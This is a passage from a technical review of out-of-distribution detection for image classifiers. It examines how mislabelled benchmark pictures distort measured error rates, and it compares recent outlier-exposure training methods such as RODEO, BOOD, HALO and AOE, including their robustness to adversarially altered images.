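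"Orange" is a reasonable answer for the flying fox photograph because ImageNet classifiers have to give one label to pictures that often contain several objects. One could object that the flying fox is the subject and a detector should reject the picture whatever is in the background, but a stronger objection is that a detector can accept a mislabelled picture for the wrong reason. If the ResNet-50 had confidently predicted "squirrel monkey", removing the picture from the test would have hidden a real mistake.

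### Correcting a measured rate

Let $c$ be the share of the test set that is mislabelled and $a$ the share of those pictures that the detector accepts. If $f$ is the acceptance rate on true outliers, the measured rate $m$ is

$$m=c\,a+(1-c)\,f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{m-c\,a}{1-c}$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures labelled as outliers, but 100 of them are actually in-distribution. If the detector accepts 200 of the pictures, including all 100 mislabelled ones, the measured FPR95 is 20%. But the detector has accepted only 100 of the 900 true outliers, so the true rate is about 11%.

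In practice, detectors don't accept every mislabelled picture. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a vision transformer before and after removing the mislabelled and unclear pictures. With the top probability as the score, its acceptance rate on Places fell from 59.5% to 39.9%. By the formula above, it must have accepted only about 73% of the mislabelled pictures, perhaps because many of the known objects were small or partly hidden. With $a=0.73$, the true rate in the example would be about 14% instead of 11%. If a detector accepted mislabelled pictures less often than true outliers, the true rate would be higher than the measured one.

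The correction is largest for good detectors. On Species, the same transformer with the Mahalanobis score accepted 49.5% of all pictures but only 16.3% of the true outliers, so about six in seven of its apparent errors involved a known class.

Mislabelled pictures also make detectors look more alike than they are. The top-probability and Mahalanobis scores were only about one point apart on the full Places sample, but the Mahalanobis score was eight points better on the cleaned sample.

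### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that a test set can't be both clean and challenging unless people check every picture. A program that could reliably filter hard outliers would already have solved the problem the set is meant to test. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by hand, with 5,879 pictures in 64 classes.

They first used dictionaries, species databases and Wikipedia to check whether each candidate class was outside ImageNet-1K. A class had to fall outside every name that ImageNet gives to a known class. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because the known class is called "orangutan" as well as *Pongo pygmaeus*, the name of the Bornean species. They kept the northern elephant seal because it is not a sea lion.

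They then inspected each picture themselves and removed it if a known object was even partly visible or if they were unsure. They also removed pictures that didn't show the outlier itself, such as photographs of animal tracks. To help them remember the 1,000 classes, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each picture. This might slightly favour similar transformers, because people are more likely to notice an object when it is listed among the predictions.

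Detectors still accept many of these verified outliers. The best combination of network and score, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 27.5% on average over the 64 classes. A ResNet-50 with the top-probability score accepted 72.4%. None of the eleven scores compared used outlier training, so the results don't directly measure outlier exposure.

The ranking of the detectors changed too. For the same transformer, a score called ViM was best on the older test sets, but the Mahalanobis score was best on NINCO. A variant of the Mahalanobis score rose from sixth to second. NINCO also contains different classes from the older sets, so cleaner labels may not explain all of these changes.

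The results for single classes are direct evidence that different networks accept the same pictures. With the Mahalanobis score, the transformer accepted 89 of the 91 pictures of Galápagos fur seals, and a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, accepted all 91, so the two networks share 89 accepted outliers in this class alone. Both often classified the seals as sea lions. The transformer also accepted 84% of doughnuts (many as bagels) and 73% of chicken quesadillas (as burritos).

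The overlap is far from complete. The ConvNeXt rarely did much better on classes where the transformer did very badly, but it also failed on some that the transformer handled well. For example, it accepted 92% of the pictures of long-tailed silverfish, while the transformer accepted 8%.

Researchers now have at least two hand-checked sets, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD contains 31,807 images in 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

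### Pictures that cannot be mislabelled

A completely black picture clearly contains no known object. Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests" made of such unambiguous pictures, each with 400 computer-generated examples, such as plain colours, stripes, noise and photographs with their pixels shuffled. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its pictures. They leave these results out of the overall average because easy successes could hide a serious weakness.

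Some scores that do well on photographs do very badly here. ViM, the Mahalanobis score and its variant each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt, ViM and the Mahalanobis score both accepted every black, white and grey picture. The top-probability score rejected all of these pictures, but on a ConvNeXt without pretraining on a larger collection, it accepted 60.5% of the pictures with horizontal stripes.

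A camera with a covered lens produces an almost black picture, so some of these failures could easily occur in use.

### A known photograph among the outliers

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, found that a photograph of an igloo in Places, a standard source of outliers, is also in ImageNet's validation set, which supplies the in-distribution test pictures. The two images have the same size and alignment, and 73% of their colour values are identical. The rest differ only because someone saved the picture again with different compression, so no detector could correctly accept one copy and reject the other.

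Their study is about zero-shot detectors, which use models like CLIP without further training on the task and so have no training outliers. But the problem with the test data would affect outlier-exposure detectors in the same way.

One duplicate doesn't show how common duplicates are. De la Jara and colleagues also measured how closely the pictures in four standard outlier sets resemble their nearest ImageNet picture. At a threshold that accepted 95% of held-out ImageNet pictures, 93.7% to 99.3% of the supposed outliers also passed. They say this does not estimate how many are mislabelled, since two photographs can look alike and show different things.

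They switched to a newer benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, for their main tests to avoid the known problems. It includes NINCO, but also the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, in which 41.6% of the sampled pictures showed an in-distribution class.

De la Jara and colleagues found that each of seven detectors accepted more than 80% of outliers on at least one of seventeen in-distribution datasets. Mislabelling could account for part of this, because for several datasets they used a shared pool of outliers without removing pictures of known classes. The detector that uses the largest logit exceeded 80% only on clip art, paintings, sketches and infographics of common objects, where such overlap is likely. Other detectors also exceeded 80% on satellite images, which ordinary photographs are much less likely to match.

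### Known classes among the training outliers

Training outliers can also belong to the in-distribution. For GOOD (2020), Bitterwolf and colleagues removed CIFAR's own images from 80 Million Tiny Images, but their sample training batches still contained CIFAR-10 classes. They say this is why they had to apply GOOD's strictest loss to only part of the outlier set to perform well on CIFAR-10.

For OE, the harm depends on how evenly the known classes appear among the training outliers. Suppose 10% of the training outliers are ordinary in-distribution pictures, in the same proportions as in the real in-distribution data, and training gives the in-distribution and outlier sets equal weight. For a typical in-distribution picture that resembles none of the true outliers, the ideal $p(i\mid x)$ falls from 1 to $1/1.1$ (about 0.91). But it still ranks every picture by how common it is among in-distribution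 pictures relative to true outliers, so an ideal discriminator would separate in-distribution pictures from true outliers as well as before.

An uneven mixture does more harm because it can also make the detector accept more outliers. Suppose dog pictures make up a tenth of the training outliers, as they do of CIFAR-10, and no other known class appears among them. For a dog, $p(i\mid x)$ is then 0.5, and the ideal OE score is at most 0.55. A detector that must accept 95% of in-distribution pictures can't reject all the dogs, so its threshold must be no higher than 0.55. It then accepts any outlier that scores above 0.55, even one that looks nothing like a dog.

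The large collections used with ImageNet classifiers probably have this problem too. Researchers chose the 50 scene types in the Places test set because they seemed absent from ImageNet-1K, but most of the pictures showed an ImageNet-1K class. Wang and colleagues used Places as training outliers for an ImageNet classifier, so they probably trained it to assign low confidence to many objects it was supposed to recognise.

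### Letters that look like digits

If a handwritten O looks exactly like a zero, the label "letter" is still correct because the writer meant an O. But the image doesn't show what the writer meant, so no detector can accept the zero and reject the O.

Such look-alikes can explain only a small part of OE's high confidence on letters, which is mostly a real failure to distinguish them from digits. If a tenth of the letters had the same scores as digits, the AUC could not exceed 95%, because each of those letters would outscore a random digit half the time. GOOD100 had an AUC of 99.0% on the same letters. So either very few of the letters are look-alikes, or GOOD100 also gives low scores to the digits they resemble.

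### Which of the earlier failures survive

OE would almost certainly still fail on CIFAR-100 if pictures of CIFAR-10 classes were removed. For the true rate of accepted outliers to be as low as 5% instead of the measured 54.1%, such pictures would have to make up more than half of CIFAR-100, even if OE accepted all of them. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked only test sets for ImageNet, but an overlap that large isn't plausible because CIFAR-100 consists mostly of things like flowers, furniture and fish.

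Mislabelling can't explain why OE's AUC fell so far on altered outliers, because the pictures showed the same things before and after the changes. It also can't explain why OE accepted flowers as apple leaves, because a detector trained with an explicit outlier class rejected nearly all of the same pictures while still accepting apple leaves.

ImageNet-O also remains difficult after cleaning. The vision transformer's acceptance rate with the top-probability score fell only from 67.8% to 62.8%.

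Galil and colleagues also found that every model was close to chance on its hardest classes, but this finding is much less secure. Ranking classes by average confidence would push any class that really belongs to the in-distribution towards the hardest level. Their benchmark still included "orange tree", for example, although "orange" is a known class. The classes that were hardest for every model are especially suspect, since every good classifier should be confident about a known object. The viceroy butterfly is an exception because it is a true outlier.

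For a similar reason, it is doubtful that ImageNet classifiers have difficulty with striped textures. Many of the striped pictures show zebras, and "zebra" is a known class.

Results that depend on the single highest-scoring outlier are the most fragile, because one picture mislabelled as an outlier can determine them. This matters less for the images of house numbers and faces that Yoon and colleagues use, which rarely contain an animal or a vehicle.

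Mislabelled pictures can also make detectors seem to share failures when they don't. Suppose two detectors each accept 200 of 1,000 supposed outliers, including the same 100 mislabelled pictures, and their errors on the other 900 are independent. We would expect both to accept about 111 of the same pictures, compared with 40 if all their decisions were independent. Their error consistency $\kappa$ would be about 0.44, even though their real errors are unrelated.

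## Training on harder outliers

If outlier-exposure detectors accept outliers that their training outliers did not cover, better training outliers should reduce these errors. Five recent methods generate outliers that resemble the in-distribution images, alter outliers during training, or change the prediction that the detector learns to give for outliers. All five improve detection, sometimes by a lot, but the resulting detectors still accept many outliers.

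### Generating outliers for each dataset

*RODEO* turns in-distribution images into outliers. It finds words related to the name of the known class, such as "nail" for "screw", drops any that are too close in meaning, and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to a picture of a screw, and a diffusion model removes the noise while CLIP steers the picture towards one of these words or descriptions. Some results may still show the known class, so *RODEO* discards those that match the class name better than an average ImageNet picture matches a wrong label.

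The detector learns to put the generated images in a background class. In training, a search alters both the in-distribution images and the outliers. The main test usually treats one class of a dataset as in-distribution and the others as outliers, then repeats this for each class. The test search also alters both, lowering the scores of in-distribution images and raising those of outliers, so these AUCs are not comparable with the adversarial AUCs given earlier. Pixel values can change by up to 8/255 in small images and 2/255 in larger ones.

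The table compares RODEO's outliers with a fixed set of ImageNet pictures, using the same training method for both.

| In-distribution images | ImageNet outliers, unaltered test | RODEO, unaltered test | ImageNet outliers, altered test | RODEO, altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 87.3% | 87.4% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| MNIST digits | 90.0% | 99.4% | 42.8% | 94.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothes | 93.0% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 87.2% |
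| Head CT scans | 61.8% | 87.3% | 1.3% | 68.6% |
| Chest X-rays (Covid-19) | 62.7% | 79.6% | 23.4% | 58.3% |
| MVTec industrial products | 64.6% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 14.9% |

RODEO gains most on digits and medical scans, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, and hardly anything on CIFAR-10, which ImageNet already covers well. We would expect this pattern if poor coverage caused much of the failure. But the test probably favours RODEO. If the known class is the digit seven, the most closely related words are presumably other numbers, so the outliers RODEO generates from them may show the same digits as the test outliers.

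Better coverage was not enough on MVTec, where the outliers are products with defects. RODEO's AUC on unaltered pictures was three points lower than with ImageNet outliers, even though its descriptions of defects should suit this task. Outliers from GOE, an older method that uses a GAN, gave a better result on altered pictures (18.0%). The defects are visible enough, since PatchCore, a detector trained without outliers, had an AUC of 99.6% on unaltered pictures, although this fell to 6.5% on altered ones.

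### Closeness and variety

*RODEO* argues that training outliers should be both close to the in-distribution data and varied, and supports this with two simplified proofs. The proof about closeness is less relevant to AUC than it seems.

Suppose each input is a single number. In-distribution inputs centre on 0 and test outliers on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the training outliers also centre on 4, the best boundary is at 2, and the detector accepts about 2% of the test outliers. If the training outliers centre on 8, the boundary moves to 4 and the detector accepts half of the test outliers. If a search can also move each test outlier 0.5 towards 0, the detector accepts 7% of them when the training outliers centre on 4 and 69% when they centre on 8.

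In this example, distant training outliers misplace the boundary but don't change the order in which the detector ranks the inputs. Its AUC is therefore the same in both cases, and so is its FPR95, because the FPR95 threshold depends only on the in-distribution inputs.

The variety of the training outliers does affect the ranking. A detector whose training outliers all lie to the right of the in-distribution data learns to score larger numbers as more suspicious, so it accepts outliers centred on −4. Training outliers on both sides would prevent this. The second proof shows the same effect in many dimensions, where training outliers spread evenly over a sphere produce a boundary that encloses the in-distribution data.

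In another experiment, using house numbers, digits or noise instead of Tiny ImageNet as the training outliers made two older detectors worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The replacements were less varied and also further from CIFAR-10, so we can't tell which difference mattered more.

*RODEO* also combines closeness and variety in a single measure, but this measure does not predict performance reliably. ImageNet pictures blended with CIFAR-10 images scored slightly higher on it than plain ImageNet pictures (3.34 against 3.21), yet training on the blends gave an AUC of 30.8% on altered images, compared with 69.3% for the plain pictures. The blends contain parts of in-distribution images, so training on them may have taught the detector to reject features that it should accept.

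### Outliers near the boundaries between classes

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, generate outliers near the places where a classifier changes its mind. They first train a network to give each image features similar to CLIP's representation of its class name. They then change each image's features in small steps that make the correct class less likely, and count the steps until the prediction changes:

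$$z^{(k+1)}=z^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_z L(z^{(k)},y)\big)$$

Here $z$ is the list of features, $y$ the correct class, $L$ the classification loss and $\alpha$ the step size, 0.015. BOOD keeps the 5% of images whose features need the fewest steps to cross the boundary, and moves those features two steps past it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then takes these features in place of a class name and produces 1,000 outliers per class. The final detector learns to separate the outliers from the in-distribution images by their energy.

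With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, BOOD accepted an average of 10.67% of outliers, compared with 40.31% for DreamOOD, an earlier method that also uses Stable Diffusion. BOOD accepted 0.2% of iSUN scenes, 2.1% of LSUN scenes, 5.1% of textures and 5.4% of house numbers, but 40.6% of Places365 scenes. Places365 accounts for three quarters of BOOD's average.

The improvement was much smaller with 100 ImageNet classes, where the average fell from 38.76% to 35.37%. BOOD still accepted 51.9% of textures. Without outlier training, a detector that measures distance to the nearest training features accepted only 12.9% of them, but it did worse than BOOD on scenes.

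Choosing images near a boundary mattered a great deal. When Liao and colleagues pushed randomly chosen features across the boundary instead, the detector accepted 44.3% of outliers with CIFAR-100. It accepted 99.6% when they chose features near the boundary but did not push them across, presumably because the training outliers were then pictures of known classes and the detector learned to reject images it should have accepted.

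However, a boundary between two known classes differs from the boundary between known and unknown classes. An ordinary classifier already has low confidence on a picture halfway between a dog and a cat. A wolf that looks clearly like a dog may be far from any boundary between known classes, and is harder for OE. None of the test sets for CIFAR-100 consisted of similar objects from unfamiliar classes, as CIFAR-10 does, so the results do not show whether BOOD helps with such outliers. Liao and colleagues did not test altered outliers or compare BOOD with a detector trained on real outliers.

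### Training against altered inputs

Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, train a classifier to resist alterations of both in-distribution images and outliers. The loss for a training outlier $x'$ is

$$\ell_{\text{out}}(x')=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,u\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x'+\delta)\big)$$

where $p(x')$ is the list of predicted probabilities, $u$ is the uniform distribution and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. Like OE's penalty, the first term is smallest when the prediction is uniform, though the two formulas differ. The second penalises the largest change in the prediction that a small alteration $\delta$ can cause. In-distribution images have the same second term, but their first term rewards the correct class.

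HALO adds a "helper" term because training on altered images tends to lower accuracy. This term doubles the alteration of each in-distribution image and trains the network to give the result the same label that an ordinary classifier gives the image with the original alteration. This discourages the network from ignoring changes much larger than the limit. The term raised the mean AUC on altered outliers from 77.9% to 80.2%. The outlier terms contributed far more, since the same training without them gave 62.6%.

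The next table shows the share of outliers accepted when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution data and TIN-597 provided the training outliers. The search could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and in the last column it changed only the outliers.

| Outliers | OE, unaltered | HALO, unaltered | HALO, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 36.9% | 57.3% | 73.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0% | 37.3% | 59.5% |
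| House numbers | 1.2% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Textures | 18.1% | 16.4% | 37.0% |
| Places365 scenes | 28.1% | 42.0% | 62.1% |
| MNIST digits | 2.4% | 43.0% | 52.3% |
| Mean | 14.4% | 35.8% | 54.6% |

OE accepted 100% of the altered outliers in every set, so HALO is a clear improvement against an attacker. But on average, HALO accepted more than twice as many unaltered outliers as OE. OE's near-perfect result on Tiny ImageNet is a poor guide to its performance on other outliers, because TIN-597 consists of other classes from much the same source.

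HALO works far better when the outliers look very different from the in-distribution data. With traffic signs as the known classes and textures as the outliers, altering the images lowered HALO's AUC only from 99.8% to 98.3%, but lowered OE's from 98.8% to 15.0%. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, HALO's AUC on altered CIFAR-10 images was 43.0%. TRADES, which trains on altered in-distribution images but uses no outliers, did slightly better at 48.1%. Cutting the number of known classes from 100 to 25 raised HALO's AUC only to 50.6%, so the large number of classes does not fully explain the low AUC.

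The search may have missed some failures. It gave ATOM an AUC of 49.8% on altered CIFAR-100 pictures, while a stronger search by Meinke and colleagues reduced the AUC of their own ATOM model to about 1% at the same limit. Differences between the models could explain part of that gap. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also checked the search on HALO. Tripling the number of steps barely changed the result, and a search that does not use the slope of the score did less damage than the main one. If flat scores had been hiding HALO's weaknesses, we would expect the slope-free search to do more damage.

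They also tested whether altered outliers transfer between HALO and ATD, a detector that trains a discriminator on the features of a robust classifier. HALO's AUC on CIFAR-100 was 85.7% on unaltered outliers, 78.3% on outliers altered to fool ATD and 67.9% on outliers altered to fool HALO itself. ATD's AUC was 84.3% on unaltered outliers, 77.7% on those altered to fool HALO and 67.7% on those altered to fool ATD. Each detector's AUC therefore fell about 40% as much on outliers altered to fool the other detector as on outliers altered to fool itself. The unaltered scores make this test easier to interpret than the transfer experiment with generated outliers, but it still doesn't measure how many of the same pictures both detectors accept.

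### Cheaper alterations and random noise

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (2025), use a much simpler alteration. They generate about 10,000 training outliers with a GAN trained on the in-distribution images, drawing its input codes from an unusually wide range so that the pictures look odd. Each outlier $x'$ then moves one step towards lower energy, which means a higher confidence score:

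$$\hat{x}'=x'-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x E(x')\big)$$

Here $E$ is the energy. The network learns to give the altered outlier a uniform prediction, as in OE.

With the energy score, this method accepted an average of 16.0% of outliers for CIFAR-10 and 24.7% for CIFAR-100, compared with 28.9% and 42.4% for OE with the same generated outliers. Most of the improvement did not depend on choosing the direction of the alteration. Adding random noise to the outliers instead lowered the rates to 16.3% and 31.2%, which achieved nearly all of the improvement for CIFAR-10 and about 60% of it for CIFAR-100.

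Two of the eight test sets were random noise, and none contained objects from the other CIFAR collection, so the results give little evidence about the hardest unaltered outliers. The test of altered outliers was also weak because it used a single step, much like the one in training, and followed the slope of the OE loss even though the detector scored pictures by their energy. The AUC stayed above 50%, but a detector can learn to resist one kind of step and still accept an outlier that a longer search finds. Botschen and colleagues also tried a longer search during training, but it gave worse detection than the single step.

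### A softer target for outliers

*AOE* (the name here stands for "Adaptive Confidence OE", not the method of Botschen and colleagues) keeps the training outliers but changes their target. It argues that the uniform target removes useful information about which known classes an outlier resembles. For one outlier, the slope of the OE loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k-1/K$. A training step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the gap between two logits to

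$$z_i-z_j-\eta\,(p_i-p_j)$$

The class with the larger logit also has the larger probability, so a small step always shrinks the gap. Suppose the known classes are cat, dog and truck, and a school bus gets logits of 0, 0 and 2. Its probabilities are about 11%, 11% and 79%. If a step could change the logits directly, one with $\eta=1$ would cut the gap between the truck and dog logits from 2 to 1.32.

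AOE instead divides the network's logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 and uses the resulting prediction as the target. With $T=2$, the target for the school bus is about 21%, 21% and 58%, and the same step would leave a gap of 1.68. The method learns $T$ along with the network.

The paper then argues that shrinking the gap too far makes in-distribution inputs and outliers harder to separate. It derives an upper limit on the difference between their average scores, in which the outliers contribute

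$$-g(\mu)-\tfrac{1}{2}g'(\mu)\,v^2,\qquad g(\mu)=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\mu}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap between an outlier's two largest logits and $v^2$ is the variance of that gap. The paper describes the second term as a penalty for shrinking the gap too much. But with ten classes, reducing $\mu$ from 2 to 0 reduces $g(\mu)$ from 0.45 to 0.10 and $\tfrac{1}{2}g'(\mu)$ from 0.12 to 0.045. Both subtractions become smaller, so these terms give no reason to stop shrinking the gap. A uniform target could still damage the features that the classifier needs for known classes, but that does not follow from these terms.

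The softer target also shrinks the gap more slowly, but may not change its final size. As long as $T$ stays above 1, the target is flatter than the current prediction, so repeated steps on the same outlier would still move the prediction towards uniform. AOE may therefore work partly as a weaker penalty. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a smaller weight on OE's penalty reduced the share of CIFAR-100 pictures that the detector accepted, which fits this explanation.

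The experiments support AOE better than the proof does. The next table gives the share of outliers accepted by CIFAR-10 classifiers that were trained with TIN-597 as the outliers. It also includes two older methods that make the training outliers harder. DOE uses the model to transform them, and DAL searches for difficult cases within a limited distance of them.

| Outliers | OE | AOE | DOE | DAL |
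|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 36.7% | 33.6% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.0% | 1.3% | 12.5% | 11.8% |
| MNIST digits | 24.7% | 21.8% | 35.7% | 55.1% |
| House numbers | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Textures | 12.1% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 13.0% |
| Places365 scenes | 14.5% | 10.7% | 13.8% | 14.3% |

AOE improved on OE for every set, though only modestly on CIFAR-100. DOE and DAL rejected more CIFAR-100 pictures but accepted many more handwritten digits. Training on harder outliers can therefore make a detector better at rejecting one kind of outlier and worse at rejecting another, even when all the detectors start with the same collection.

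With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, AOE reduced acceptance of house numbers from 51.8% to 24.7%, but acceptance of CIFAR-10 only from 61.3% to 59.9%. This failure is not visible in the paper's average of about 30% for outliers close to the known classes, because that average combines the CIFAR-10 result with 0.3% acceptance on Tiny ImageNet, the same source as the training outliers.

With 200 ImageNet classes as the known classes, AOE accepted 62.6% of the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, compared with 64.2% for OE. Many pictures in that set may show known classes, but AOE also accepted 39.0% of NINCO, which people had checked by hand. The paper does not test altered outliers. According to the paper, AOE's target becomes nearly uniform when the training outliers are very unlike the known classes, so AOE then has little advantage over OE.

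### What the methods cost

The methods that leave the in-distribution images unaltered have little effect on accuracy. Adversarial outlier exposure lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points on CIFAR-100 compared with OE. BOOD was one point less accurate than a plain classifier on CIFAR-100 and slightly more accurate on 100 ImageNet classes. AOE was slightly more accurate than OE on all three of its in-distribution sets.

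HALO's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.2%, about ten points below the 94.6% that *AOE* reports for OE with the same type of network. The lower accuracy seems to come from training on altered in-distribution images, since TRADES and the helper method both do this without outliers and their accuracies were 80.6% and 83.6%.

RODEO's detector usually has only one known class, so AUC is a more useful measure of its loss of performance on unaltered pictures than classification accuracy. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, its AUC was 87.4%, against 99.6% for EXOE, a detector based on CLIP. Altering the pictures reduced EXOE's AUC to 0.3% and RODEO's to 70.2%. RODEO is therefore a reasonable choice if someone is likely to alter the inputs, but a poor one if the main concern is unfamiliar photographs.

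### Results from other researchers

Each of the five methods' results come from the paper that introduced it, and none of those papers tests any of the other four. RODEO was tested most thoroughly against altered inputs. The search for those inputs targeted the detector's own score, took 1,000 steps and started from ten random points, and two other searches gave almost the same average. RODEO may still be weaker than these results suggest, because ACET and ATOM also looked much stronger before other researchers designed better searches for them.

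The papers retest older methods, sometimes with very different results. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, and both in-distribution and outlier images altered by up to 8/255, ALOE had an average AUC of 5.0% in *RODEO* and about 36% in the tests by Lyons Keenan and colleagues. The outlier sets differed, but ALOE's results on unaltered images also differed (97.8% and about 77%), so the two papers probably tested quite different versions of the method.

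Results on unaltered outliers vary too. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, VOS, which generates outliers as features instead of pictures, accepted 78.5% of house numbers in the comparison by Liao and colleagues and 47.2% in *AOE*. The two comparisons used different networks, but the 31-point gap between them is slightly larger than BOOD's average improvement over DreamOOD. Researchers would need to run the methods with the same network and training recipe to find out how much of a reported gain comes from the training outliers.
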